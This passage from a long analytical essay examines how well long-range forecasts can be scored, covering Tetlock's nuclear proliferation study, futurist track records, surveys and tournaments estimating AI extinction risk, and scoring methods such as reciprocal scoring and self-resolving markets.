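Scores get worse with the horizon in every column, including the base-rate column. More events happen in 25 years than in five, which makes it harder to score well, as with the uncertainty term in the Brier score. The gap between the forecasters and the base rate is therefore a better guide to how skill changes with the horizon. On nuclear weapons, the experts' score at 25 years is half that of the base rate, so they had lost little or no skill. On borders, forecasters beat the base rate by about a third at five years but by only an eighth at 25, and the experts were no better than anyone else.

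Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* by measuring discrimination, the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to one that didn't, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives a score of 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1. As the horizon lengthened from 5 to 25 years, the nuclear experts' score fell only from 0.98 to 0.97, and the non-experts' from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, both groups' scores fell from 0.86 to about 0.75.

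The forecasts for individual countries show where the experts gained their advantage. On average, they gave India, Pakistan and North Korea a 71% to 75% chance of getting nuclear weapons within 25 years, and all three tested them. Non-experts gave each of the three a little over 50%. But the experts weren't simply more alarmed about every country. Non-experts gave higher probabilities than the experts did to Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Saudi Arabia, which had reasons to want a bomb but never built one. The experts' worst miss was Iran, at 52%.

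The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggested that nuclear weapons were easier to forecast than border changes because their causes are more regular. A country needs the technology, a reason to want the weapon, and leaders willing to put up with sanctions, whereas borders move for too many different reasons. In Treisman's own research, the effect of economic development on democracy is easier to predict in the long run than in the short run. Accuracy falls with the horizon if the things a forecaster can't see accumulate, but it can rise if they cancel out.

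Some of the disagreement between forecasters seems to have been noise of this second kind. Averaging their forecasts improved accuracy most at 25 years, and a simple average did slightly better there than a more sophisticated method that tries to combine what different forecasters know.

### How much 13 and 34 people can prove

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the study's weaknesses. The samples were small and the test of expertise was crude. Forecasters had to decide quickly, at about one country a minute, and could choose only multiples of 10%. Because the events were so rare, 65% of answers were zero. The researchers also picked the questions to be answerable, and the period turned out to be calm. They wanted to show that some long-range forecasting is possible, and didn't claim to have measured how good it usually is.

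The sample of events is even smaller than the sample of people, since only three countries became declared nuclear powers. The researchers asked in two years and over three horizons, so those countries account for all ten positive cases, and Pakistan alone accounts for five. The paper's significance tests count 126 combinations of country and period as separate observations, so they probably overstate the strength of the result. The experts might have understood proliferation in general, or they might have been right about South Asia and North Korea for reasons that wouldn't help predict the next three countries.

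The researchers checked how much the result depends on luck by rescoring the forecasts as if history had gone differently. If Iran had become a nuclear power after 2008, the experts would have kept their lead, since they had given it a higher probability than the non-experts had. But they had given nuclear war a lower probability, so if one had broken out between 1997 and 2007, they would have scored worse on that question than the non-experts, 0.85 against 0.73. A forecaster can build up an excellent record by giving low probabilities to disasters, as long as none happens. This is a serious problem for judging forecasts of extinction by the forecaster's past scores.

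Tetlock and colleagues also fitted a curve to the decline in accuracy and extended it to 100 years. On this projection, nuclear experts would still easily beat a forecaster who always says 50%, while border forecasts would be no better than that forecaster's soon after 50 years. The comparison makes the experts look good because always saying 50% scores very badly on rare events. The projection also runs 75 years past the 25 years of scores, so it has all the problems of the growth curves in the previous section.

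### Adding up a yearly risk

Forecasts over long periods go wrong in another way that has nothing to do with knowledge of the subject. If an event has a probability f of happening each year, and the years are independent, the probability that it happens at least once in T years is

1 − (1 − f)^T

With a 1% chance of nuclear war each year, the chance of at least one war in a century is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63.4%. People can easily get this wrong by adding up the yearly chances, which gives 100%, or by treating 1% as a level of danger that is the same over any period, which gives 1%. In the study, forecasts over 10 and 25 years were closer to the compounding formula than to simple addition, but most people who gave 10% or more for the first five years raised their forecasts too little for the longer periods.

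The 1997 group also estimated the probability that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. The 100-year question stays open until 2097. The table compares the average estimates with the probabilities the formula gives if the risk in the first decade stays constant.

| | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear experts | 5% | 11% | 29% | 40% |
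| Formula, starting from the experts' 5% | 5% | 12% | 23% | 40% |
| Non-experts | 13% | 18% | 30% | 42% |
| Formula, starting from the non-experts' 13% | 13% | 29% | 50% | 75% |

The experts' averages are close to what a constant risk of 0.5% a year would give. The non-experts' averages seem to rise far too little from the decade to the century, but some of this apparent mistake could be disagreement within the group, because averages can mislead here, as with the average yearly rate in Tarsney's formula. Suppose that half of a group gives 0% for the first decade and the other half gives 26%, for an average of 13%. If everyone compounds correctly, the first half will still give 0% for the century and the second half will give 95%. The average will then be about 48%, well below the 75% that comes from compounding the 13% average.

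The two groups' forecasts started far apart but ended almost the same, so knowing which group had the better record hardly changes the forecast for 2097. Tetlock and colleagues had hoped that experts' better scores over 25 years would help to choose between forecasts for the century.

### Why old predictions teach so little

One could look up old predictions instead of waiting 25 years to check new ones. Luke Muehlhauser tried this for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, and found he could learn very little from them.

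Many old forecasts are too vague to judge. One from 1964 was that there would be "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, with no explanation of what would count. Precise forecasts can be hard to check too. When researchers checked a 1967 forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 or over in 2000, the two sources they found disagreed, and one counted people from the age of 15. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so someone who was right half the time might have been well calibrated or very overconfident. They often had little reason to be careful, since nobody planned to check their forecasts. Nobody can say whether their successes were impressive without a simple rival forecast of the same events.

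Muehlhauser also doubted the common claim that Tetlock's earlier results showed accuracy falling to chance after five years. Accuracy did fall, but less than the claim had led him to expect. He found a further hint in an unpublished report on one of Tetlock's later tournaments. About a year before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did no better than chance, but superforecasters did much better and were about as accurate as they were eight months later. This is compatible with a slow decline over longer periods, though the data cover barely more than a year.

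*Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) examines one of the most famous works of professional futurism, in which Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations in 1967 that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright later had eight experts grade the predictions, and the panel judged about 45% to be accurate. Three of the four best-rated predictions were about computers and communication, including "pervasive business use of computers", and two of the four worst-rated were about human hibernation.

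Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on the list, which Muehlhauser takes to mean that they expected about that share to come true. He notes that they called a second list less likely, yet would have bet on its items at odds of up to five to one, which implies a probability of 83%, so they must have given everything on the first list more than that. If they gave each prediction 90% and 45% came true, their Brier score was 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% every time. They insisted that the book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future. That may be fair for its scenarios, but it is hard to read a list of "very likely" inventions as anything other than predictions.

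### Are futurists any good?

The economist Tyler Cowen challenged people who make claims about the distant future to show how well past thinkers' predictions had turned out, without choosing only thinkers who became famous for being right. Karnofsky responded in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* by assessing three science-fiction writers' predictions, mostly made 30 to 50 years ahead or more. Karnofsky concluded that Isaac Asimov got about half of his right, including some that were far from obvious. Arthur C. Clarke was right about as often, though his successes were less impressive, and Robert Heinlein was right about 35% of the time.

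The programmer Dan Luu reached the opposite conclusion in *Futurist predictions*. He took his futurists from a Wikipedia list to avoid choosing them himself. According to *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, a short summary of his post, he judged their record quite bad overall and counted this against today's attempts to forecast the long-term future. *Dan Luu on futurist predictions*, a reply focused on his criticism of Karnofsky, objects that Luu evaluates track records in an unusual way.

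Estimates of the accuracy of Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who has predicted a singularity, depend heavily on who grades his predictions. Luu examines a widely repeated claim that 86% came true, which counts 115 of 147 as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct" because they were off by only a year or two. Volunteers who independently graded his predictions for 2009 found them about evenly divided between right and wrong. His predictions for 2019 came from the same 1999 book, and *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020) reports that more than half were strongly wrong. His accuracy thus fell clearly between 10 and 20 years, among predictions made at the same time. *Assessing Kurzweil*, the earlier of the two assessments, still called him an acceptable forecaster, because even 30% accuracy would be much better than chance for such specific predictions, but one with "very poor self-assessment".

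Karnofsky admits that there is no clear benchmark for a good record, and I think that is what the dispute comes down to.

A hit rate doesn't show how good a forecaster was unless we can also estimate how surprising the predictions were. Asimov did very well to get half of his predictions right if well-informed people of the time would have given each a 10% chance, but if they would have given each 60%, fewer came true than they would have expected. Nobody polled them, so careful readers can disagree about whether his record is good.

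There are very few forecasts to grade at horizons beyond a century. Tarsney writes in *Can we predictably improve the far future?* that it is very hard to find anyone who made accurate, non-trivial predictions that far ahead, and fairly easy to find notable failures.

### How fast skill decays

The economists David Rhys Bernard and Eva Vivalt ask whether anyone can forecast the far future in a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). According to *When Decay Meets Stakes*, an essay that responds to the book, they take the cautious view that forecasts of the near future can be informative but are fragile when conditions change, which makes it hard to chain them into a forecast of the distant future. Vivalt's earlier research supports this view, as she found that the results of aid programmes varied so much that success in one place was limited evidence of success in another.

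The essay proposes measuring how fast forecasting skill decays instead of arguing about whether the far future is knowable. It treats skill as decaying at a constant yearly rate, as the persistence of a state does in Tarsney's model. Tetlock's results allow a rough estimate of that rate. If we rescale his measure of discrimination so that guessing is 0 and perfection is 1, skill on borders fell from 0.72 at five years to 0.50 at 25. At that rate, it halves about every 38 years. On nuclear weapons, non-experts' skill halves about every 140 years, and experts' skill declines too little to measure from the rounded figures. In the later tournament, ordinary forecasters had no skill left after one year on faster-moving questions.

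Two points are not enough to show that the decay follows this curve, so it is not a sound basis for looking 140 years ahead. But the differences between subjects are so large that there is no general answer to how far ahead people can forecast, and a rate measured on one subject can't simply be applied to another. No one has measured a rate for the aftermath of superhuman intelligence, because no forecast of it has settled.

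### Forecasts of AI, and forecasts by AI

Some recent AI forecasts, such as *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, are detailed enough to grade within months. Its forecasters judged that progress had run at about 70–90% of the predicted pace. An error in the predicted pace grows with the horizon, like an error in the drift of a random walk. At that rate, a milestone that the scenario puts 10 months after publication would arrive 1 to 4 months late, and one at 30 months would arrive 3 to 13 months late.

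This is a respectable result for a forecast with so many specific claims, although the forecasters graded their own work and had to decide how to weigh milestones that came early against ones that came late. It covers less than a year and a half, and Todd's comparison of AI forecasts with later progress, in which superforecasters did badly, covered 18 months. Neither included a question about what happens to people once superhuman AI exists.

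In October 2025, the best AI systems were not far behind superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's leaderboard. But the Institute started that leaderboard in 2024, so it could not yet have scored forecasts made much more than a year ahead. An AI system that matches superforecasters over a few months might lose accuracy faster or slower than they do at longer horizons.

Testing a language model on old questions would avoid the wait for outcomes, but the model's training text usually contains the answers. If someone asks it to forecast from 1997 whether North Korea will test a nuclear weapon, its answer may draw on accounts of the 2006 test. Developers could avoid this by training a model only on text written before 1997, and then score its 25-year forecasts without waiting 25 years. They would need enough old text to train a capable model, and they would have to make sure that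 none of it was later material with the wrong date.

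## Expert probabilities that cannot be checked for decades

No forecaster has a track record on the aftermath of superhuman AI, but thousands of people have estimated probabilities for it. An organiser can survey a large group once, question the same panel every few months, or run a tournament in which participants debate and revise their estimates. With each method, the organiser defines an event and a deadline, asks each person for a probability, and usually publishes the median (the middle answer).

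The median of a group's forecasts doesn't show how extreme the highest ones are. If five people put the probability of extinction at 0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 5% and 30%, the median is 1% but the mean is 7.3%, mostly because of the last person. The median would still be 1% if that person had said 2%. Someone deciding how much to spend on prevention might care a great deal whether that forecast was 2% or 30%.

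### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the most thorough exercise of this kind, in which 80 experts and 89 superforecasters forecast threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants first made forecasts alone, then joined separate online groups for experts and superforecasters. Finally, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and participants debated again and resubmitted their forecasts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on this, and they could earn money for persuading others as well as for being accurate.

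The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor report the range of estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction before 2100 in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024).

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The medians differ by a factor of eight, and the experts differ among themselves by even more. The organisers reported that debate changed few participants' minds, even among the most active. In a follow-up study, they traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go well beyond AI.

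The two groups in the tournament seem to have heard the same arguments and given them very different weights. If they had simply known different facts, months of discussion should have brought them closer. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites research by Field that attributes part of experts' disagreement to how much they have encountered the main arguments about AI safety. That could explain a gap at the start of the tournament, but it doesn't explain well why the gap remained at the end.

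### What the first settled questions showed

The tournament also included questions with early deadlines, so that the organisers could later ask whether the more accurate forecasters held a particular view of the long run. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had settled. The Institute published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

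Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probabilities they assigned to AI's actual results on three language model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
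| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better every time. If the four results were independent, we could multiply the probabilities in each column, and the evidence would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depend on how fast language models improved. If they count as a single piece of evidence, the ratio is only between 2 and 4 to 1.

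The experts did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but were closer to the truth only on AI. They may have been more accurate there because they understood AI better, or because people who work on a technology tend to expect rapid progress and AI happened to progress rapidly.

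Across all the settled questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Members of the public did far worse. Individual forecasters in both groups did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

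Participants' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of the long-run risks. The most accurate quarter were not clearly more or less worried than the rest.

This isn't strong evidence that skill and worry are unrelated, because 38 questions are too few to measure skill well. Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* estimates that it takes around 100 questions to separate consistently good forecasters from lucky ones. If skill accounted for a quarter of the variation in people's scores and luck for the rest, a true correlation of 0.4 between skill and worry would show up as 0.2. A true correlation of 0.2 would show up as 0.1, which is hard to distinguish from zero in a group this size.

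More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The result will be better evidence of who understood the speed of AI progress than of who was right to fear it.

### Larger surveys, and what the wording does

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. The group behind it, AI Impacts, has polled the field repeatedly since 2016. The survey asked about outcomes as bad as human extinction in four different ways. According to DailyAI, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, depending on the version of the question. The median answer therefore reached 10% on at least one version but not on all of them.

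The version with the higher median was specifically about extinction caused by humans being unable to control advanced AI. That is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more probable than extinction by AI in general. Different people answered each version, so chance might explain some of the gap. But people often judge a specific scenario more likely than a general category that includes it, so an organiser could double the headline figure by asking about one.

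The same survey produced a much larger effect when it asked about timing. Respondents gave even odds that machines could outperform humans at every possible task by 2047, but even odds that every occupation could be fully automated only by 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, it is hard to see how both answers could be right.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the framing of the extinction questions. The questions covered extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which combines two outcomes, extinction and loss of control. A respondent who thought that humans would survive comfortably under machine rule could answer 20%, and a headline could report that as the chance of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor also complain of non-response bias, because worried researchers may have been more willing to take part. Grace and colleagues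 found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which is reassuring about characteristics they could look up, but nobody knows how worried the non-respondents were. AI Impacts argues in its *FAQ* on the survey's methodology that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the survey is.

The Institute's expert panel, which also forecast when AGI would arrive, began with 339 members. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's survey round of May and June 2026. Members estimated the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. If progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant in 2030, the median estimate is 2%. If progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median is 10%.

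| Group | Event | Probability by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 3% |
| Metaculus users, March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction caused by AI | about 3% |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | 10% |

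The figure for Metaculus, a public forecasting website, comes from *The Economics of p(doom)* and is a mean, while the others are medians. The table can't show whether experts have become more or less worried, because the panel and the AI experts who gave estimates in 2022 are different people, and the panel's 2% assumes slow progress. These differences may explain why the panel's 2% for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity is lower than the 3% that the 2022 experts gave for extinction, a much narrower event.

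Two members of the panel could agree on both conditional figures and still disagree about the total risk. If these two scenarios were the only ones, someone who gives rapid progress a 10% chance should put the total risk at 2.8%, and someone who gives it a 60% chance should put it at 6.8%. By 2030, they will know which of them was right about the speed of progress, but not whether either conditional figure was accurate.

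The panel's superforecasters gave a 70% chance that AI will cause an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, compared with 62% from the experts and 35% from the public, so they aren't simply optimists. Some panellists explained that they expect serious accidents but also expect people to respond before anything kills a tenth of humanity, which is a consistent position.

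### Ten quiet years

It might seem that we could just wait a while and see which forecasters look foolish. Suppose that one forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 1% a century and another at 30%, and that each thinks the risk is the same every year. The probability that each gives to surviving ten years is

first forecaster: 0.99^0.1 = 0.999

second forecaster: 0.70^0.1 = 0.965

Under Bayes' rule, an observer multiplies the odds in favour of the first forecaster by the ratio of the probabilities the two forecasters gave to what happened. After ten years without extinction, that ratio is 0.999/0.965, or about 1.035, so an observer who began by trusting them equally would now give the first a 50.9% chance of being right. A century without extinction would multiply the odds by only 1.41, and reaching 20 to 1 would take more than 860 years.

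It is even harder to tell which of the tournament's forecasters are right. If we spread their medians of 3% and 0.38% evenly over the years from 2022 to 2100, a decade without the event shifts the odds between the two forecasts by about a third of 1%.

Most worried forecasters don't assume that the risk is constant. Many expect nearly all of the danger to come after somebody builds superhuman AI, so quiet years before then are no evidence against them. Waiting is more informative if a forecaster expects the danger soon. Suppose the second forecaster puts 20 of her 30 percentage points in the next ten years. If the decade passes quietly, the odds shift by 25% towards the first forecaster, and the second should lower her estimate for the remaining ninety years to 12.5%. Worried forecasters would be easier to test if they published how their risk is spread over time, and not just a total for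 the century.

### Nearer questions on which the sides disagree

Forecasters can also look for questions that will be settled sooner and whose answers should change their minds. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried participants, all experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The participants worked together to find "cruxes", the questions settling by 2030 whose answers were expected to change their estimates the most.

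To find out how good a crux is, each person gives three probabilities: that the event happens, that a catastrophe follows if it does, and that one follows if it doesn't. The person's present estimate of the risk of catastrophe must equal the average of the last two, weighted by how likely the event is to happen or not. For example, a worried forecaster at 20% might think there is a one-in-three chance of a result that would lower her estimate to 5%. The opposite result would then have to raise it to 27.5%.

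The rule is much more restrictive for a sceptic. Someone whose estimate is 0.12% can give at most a 1.2% chance to any result that would raise it to 10%, since 1.2% of 10% is 0.12%. If the sceptics are consistent, they must expect almost every possible crux to barely change their estimates. Even open-minded sceptics will therefore probably still be far from the worried group in 2030.

Neither side moved much towards the other during the project's discussions, and the participants expected one of the best cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of twenty. The two groups were much closer when asked about a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years, with the sceptics giving about 30% and the worried group about 40%. Much of the dispute may therefore be about how soon things go wrong.

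Real events settle cruxes, which is a great advantage, but they test only the first of the three probabilities. A forecaster who correctly predicts that AI will reach some dangerous ability by 2029 earns a good score, but nobody has checked her claim that the ability makes extinction more likely. Two sides that share a mistaken picture of how a catastrophe would begin could choose questions based on it, move closer to agreement as the answers come in, and both be wrong.

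### Scoring people on each other's forecasts

Reciprocal scoring is a way to score forecasts without knowing the outcome. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed dividing good forecasters into two teams that can't communicate. Each forecaster predicts the other team's median forecast and is paid more for a closer prediction.

Their own example shows why rewarding forecasters for agreeing might produce accurate answers. Anna, Bob and Charlie have to estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Once they agree on any of these, nobody gains by changing alone. But if everyone knows that Anna will do the work regardless, and that hard work leads everyone to the same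 answer, Bob and Charlie have to do the work too in order to match her. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the accurate answer as a Schelling point, an option people choose because they expect others to choose it.

Karger and colleagues also give a more general model in which forecasters care about both the truth and the prize. Its consequence is that a forecaster does best to report

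(a × her own estimate + b × the forecast she expects from the others) / (a + b)

where a measures how much she cares about the truth and b how much she cares about the prize. In the model, everyone's information is unbiased, so her best guess of what the others will say is simply her own estimate. Both terms are then the same, and she reports what she believes.

If a forecaster thinks that the others are biased, matching their answer and reporting what she believes require different numbers. If she puts a risk at 1%, expects the other team to say 5%, and cares four times as much about the prize as about the truth, her best report is 4.2%. Karger and colleagues reply that it wouldn't be sensible to expect a bias from people with excellent records. That is fair for elections, but on extinction every participant in the tournament had reason to expect a bias, since two groups of highly qualified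 people gave answers that differed by a factor of eight. The organiser's choice of panel would largely have decided the answer, because a forecaster paid for matching the superforecasters should have said about 0.38%, and one paid for matching the AI experts about 3%.

The method did well in its first test. In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 members of the public ten questions about the end of that month, including Covid cases, oil prices and the temperature in Sydney. They promised one group bonuses for accuracy and another group bonuses for matching a panel of superforecasters, while a third group knew that nobody would score them. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median score was −0.53 in the group paid for accuracy, −0.52 in the group paid for matching the panel and −0.34 in the third group. On a second measure, which took account of people's whole range of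 estimates, the group paid for accuracy did slightly better than the group paid for matching.

This shows that people take more care when they expect to be compared with good forecasters. But the test used questions on which there was plenty of evidence, and its panel had earned its reputation on similar questions. Anyone asked what a superforecaster would say about oil prices in three weeks will naturally start by estimating those prices.

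For the second test, in the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen excellent forecasters estimated how 13 policies would affect American deaths from Covid. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. They also forecast total deaths if policy didn't change, which could be checked against the actual count. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September.

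Those totals were hard to predict, and the figure for 2020 was within the range the forecasters had considered plausible. Still, the two teams had read much the same models and news stories, so their agreement was a poor guide to how far off they might be. Nobody can observe the effects of the policies directly, so the teams' estimates of those effects could not be checked against a count, as their forecasts of deaths could. For example, they considered a three-week stay-at-home order the most effective single measure. Several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders, though many of the orders studied were less strict.

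Most participants said afterwards that they had always reported their true beliefs, but 7 of the 19 who completed the survey said they sometimes hadn't. Those seven estimated that their answers differed from their true beliefs by about 15% on average.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that reciprocal scoring works only if effort brings people closer to the truth, and that there may be too little evidence about extinction for effort to help much. They also note that entrants in a future tournament can look up the medians from the last one. Those medians are now an obvious choice for people trying to match each other's answers, so later estimates could cluster around them even if nobody has learned anything.

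*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) proposes similar scoring for other things experts can't check, such as how revealing a question or how insightful an explanation is. The risk is probably greater there, because people are likely to find an explanation insightful if they already agree with it.

### Markets that the last forecaster settles

In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) try to fix one weakness of reciprocal scoring by judging forecasters against someone who knows more than they do. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast, the market has a fixed chance of closing. The last forecast then stands in for the outcome. The organiser pays the last few forecasters a flat fee, and pays the others according to how much closer they moved the market to that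 final forecast.

If a forecaster moves the market from probability p to q and the last person reports r, her payment is

r × ln(q/p) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose that she raises the forecast from 20% to 40%. If the last person says 50%, she earns 0.20 units, but if the last person says 20%, she loses 0.09. Someone who merely repeats the current forecast always gets zero, so there is no money in a market where everyone says the same thing.

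A dishonest forecaster might try to mislead whoever reports last. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that this stops being profitable once enough other people have contributed information in between, because their information outweighs hers. The number needed depends on how accurate the information is. If each person has a private clue that is right 70% of the time, the paper's formula guarantees that with 45 later clues, a forecaster can shift the report she expects from the last person by at most one percentage point. If the clues are right only 55% of the time, the same guarantee requires 461. Clues about whether superhuman AI will destroy humanity are presumably weak. Everyone who supplies the later clues must also be close enough to the end to receive the flat fee, which gives them no financial reason to think hard.

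The proof assumes that the clues are independent given the true answer. A hundred forecasters who have read the same three books have far fewer than a hundred independent clues. If each treats the earlier forecasts as new evidence, the organiser will pay them for becoming more and more confident in the books' claims.

It also assumes that everyone starts from the same prior, meaning the probabilities they would give before seeing any private information, and that everyone reasons perfectly and knows that the others do. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that such people can't keep disagreeing once they know each other's probabilities. The tournament's participants knew each other's probabilities of AI extinction and kept disagreeing for months, which is direct evidence that at least one of these assumptions is false on that question. In such a market, a forecaster would have to guess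 whether the next people to arrive would be more like the superforecasters or the AI experts, and the price might depend mainly on who arrived last.

The paper is theoretical, and Srinivasan and colleagues say that tests of related methods have been few, with mixed results. In one real case, researchers ran an ordinary market on whether scientific findings would replicate, then paid traders according to the final prices because the replications took much longer than planned. The market predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly, but this is weaker evidence for settling markets on their own prices than it seems. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) observes that the traders had believed throughout that they were betting on the replications. If they had known the final price would determine their winnings, they would have had a reason to bet on what other traders would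 do. The survey calls an ordinary market settled on its own price a bubble without any fundamental value.

### Whether governments should use the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that probabilities of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They don't object to researchers or companies using them, but they argue that governments owe the public a justification, especially for burdensome measures such as restricting the release of AI models. They see only three ways to justify a probability.

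Forecasters can estimate a probability by counting similar cases, as insurers do with car accidents. No similar case exists for human extinction caused by AI, and suggested comparisons, such as the extinction of animal species or the industrial revolution, don't help estimate the chance of losing control of a superintelligence. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal adds that extrapolating from the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low figure, but only for today's technology.

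A forecaster can also base a probability on a theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and understand the physics well enough to work out how often large ones should occur. Nobody has an equivalent theory of how societies govern new technology, so forecasters are left with personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". We might still trust a forecaster's judgement if they had a good record.

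One argument is that no track record could be good enough to show that a forecaster judges tiny risks well. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and another is just as good except that she never goes below 1%. If the events' true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would get the better Brier score. A forecaster could exaggerate tiny risks a thousandfold throughout her career without it showing in her scores.

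The trillion depends on the unhelpful assumption that the two people forecast different events, so that most of the difference in their scores comes from luck in which events they got. If both forecast the same events, the luck largely cancels out, and a similar calculation gives about 80,000 forecasts. If all the events had true probabilities below 1%, about 800 would be enough. In principle, an organiser could detect this kind of exaggeration with a well-designed test of rare events. It would be much harder to show that someone who is well calibrated on plane crashes and lottery wins is also well calibrated on superintelligence, and I think Narayanan and Kapoor are right on this point.

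They also suspect that the published numbers are too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to go into AI research, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules also set no limit on the penalty for giving 0% to something that happens, which encourages forecasters to choose the upper end of their range. The scoring argument is weaker than the selection argument, because someone who considers 0.1% and 10% equally likely to be right should act as if the chance were about 5%, and a rule that leads her to report 5% is working properly.

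Defenders of forecasting reply that a government has to decide something, and its decision will imply a view of the risk whether or not anyone writes it down. Suppose that a safety measure costs $10 billion and would prevent a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that would do $100 trillion of damage. It is worth the money if the chance of catastrophe is above

$10 billion / (0.1 × $100 trillion) = 0.1%

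A government that rejects the measure as poor value is treating the risk as below 0.1%, even if its ministers say nobody can know it. Writing the number down at least lets other people challenge it.

The example also shows that the experts' disagreement affects the decision only when the threshold falls between their estimates. The tournament's medians for the chance of this catastrophe, 0.38% and 3%, are both above 0.1%, so both groups should support the measure. If it cost $200 billion, the threshold would be 2%, and they would disagree. *The Economics of p(doom)* takes a similar approach. It examines how much risk a well-meaning planner would accept in return for faster economic growth, instead of estimating the risk itself. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, grants that experts' judgement may be the best evidence available, but points out that policymakers can ask experts about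 their uncertainty without demanding a single probability. Either approach would suit Narayanan and Kapoor better than a headline figure, but both still depend on somebody's judgement of which risks are plausible.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and that help even if the risk is negligible. One reader replied that, given the uncertainty, policies should also work if the risk is high, which seems correct. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, but it doesn't lower the risk. They also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, which is itself a forecast about the same unprecedented event.

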